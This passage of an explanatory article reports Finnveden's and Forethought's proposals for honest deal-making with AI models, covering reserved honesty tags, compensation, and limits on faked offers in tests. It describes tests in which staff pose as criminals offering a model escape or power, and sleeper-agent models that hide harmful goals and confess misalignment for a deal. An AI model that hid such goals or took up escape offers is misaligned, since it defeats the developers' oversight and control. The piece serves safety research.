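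Finnveden first replies that developers can keep testing models with fake chances to seize power without undermining real offers, as long as they don't fake deals too. He thinks they could even tell models that some of what they see is false, without saying which parts, and keep most of the benefit of the tests. He lists situations where people should be honest, such as when they pay a model for information about its goals or ask whether it consents to its work.

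Finnveden thinks companies should not fake offers from well-meaning outsiders who want to give an AI something, perhaps because they think it is being mistreated. But he thinks it is reasonable to undermine trust in offers from criminals or hostile governments. By that standard, a tester could pose as a criminal offering to help a model escape, but should not pose as a charity offering it money for honest answers.

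The line would be hard to draw in some cases. A sincere campaigner for AI rights might also offer to help a model escape, and a model that has met many people posing as criminals may not believe that a real charity is genuine. Finnveden tried to find a more precise rule but couldn't find one.

Another reply is to mark honest statements. Forethought's draft, written for an imaginary company called MAGMA, would reserve a pair of tags for them. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would filter them out of anything a customer typed, so an outsider who imitated the offer would have trouble imitating the tags. An officer would review the use of the tags every quarter. The tags resemble a costly signal, because a company that lied between them would lose the trust that made them useful.

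The weak point is that the company controls the evidence for its own honesty. Finnveden explains that a secret key wouldn't solve this because he knows of no scheme that a model could check without outside tools, which someone could tamper with. He and Forethought hope that years of public discussion would appear in the model's training data and be too hard to fake. That seems plausible for a capable model, but nobody can be sure what would convince it.

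Finnveden also proposes that the company try to compensate any model that harms its own interests by trusting a false offer. The company would keep the model and its records so that it could do this later. Tags make an offer more likely to be honest, whereas compensation removes the five-unit loss in the example with 50 and five units. A model that fully believed in the compensation could accept even if only one offer in 100 was honest.

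Finnveden admits that compensation has limits. A company couldn't repay an AI for giving up a good chance of ruling the world, and a promise about the distant future means nothing to an AI that cares only about the next year. Forethought's draft states a general intention to compensate but makes no firm commitment, because the details are not settled.

This would make some research harder. Forethought points out that a model can't stay aware of the company's honesty policy during an experiment in which it doesn't know it is an AI. The draft allows such experiments but forbids false offers of cooperation in them. Finnveden adds that developers sometimes need to test a model against every lie an attacker might tell, including lies about deals. They would have to warn that model to expect such lies, and it could then no longer trust their offers. He expects developers will rarely need to run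 these tests on a model they also want to make deals with.

Researchers have a mixed record of keeping deals with AI models. According to Finnveden, researchers in one experiment offered something very like a deal to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to hide a harmful goal, and didn't follow through when it confessed. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises. Some of what Claude had read about its situation was still false, so the negotiation was not fully honest.

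The replies work best when a company talks to its own model, because the company can control the tags and keep the records. A well-meaning outsider can do neither. Finnveden suggests that companies could offer the honesty marker to outsiders who agree to let someone check their messages for lies. That would distinguish approved outsiders, but the model still couldn't tell a sincere stranger without approval from a plant.
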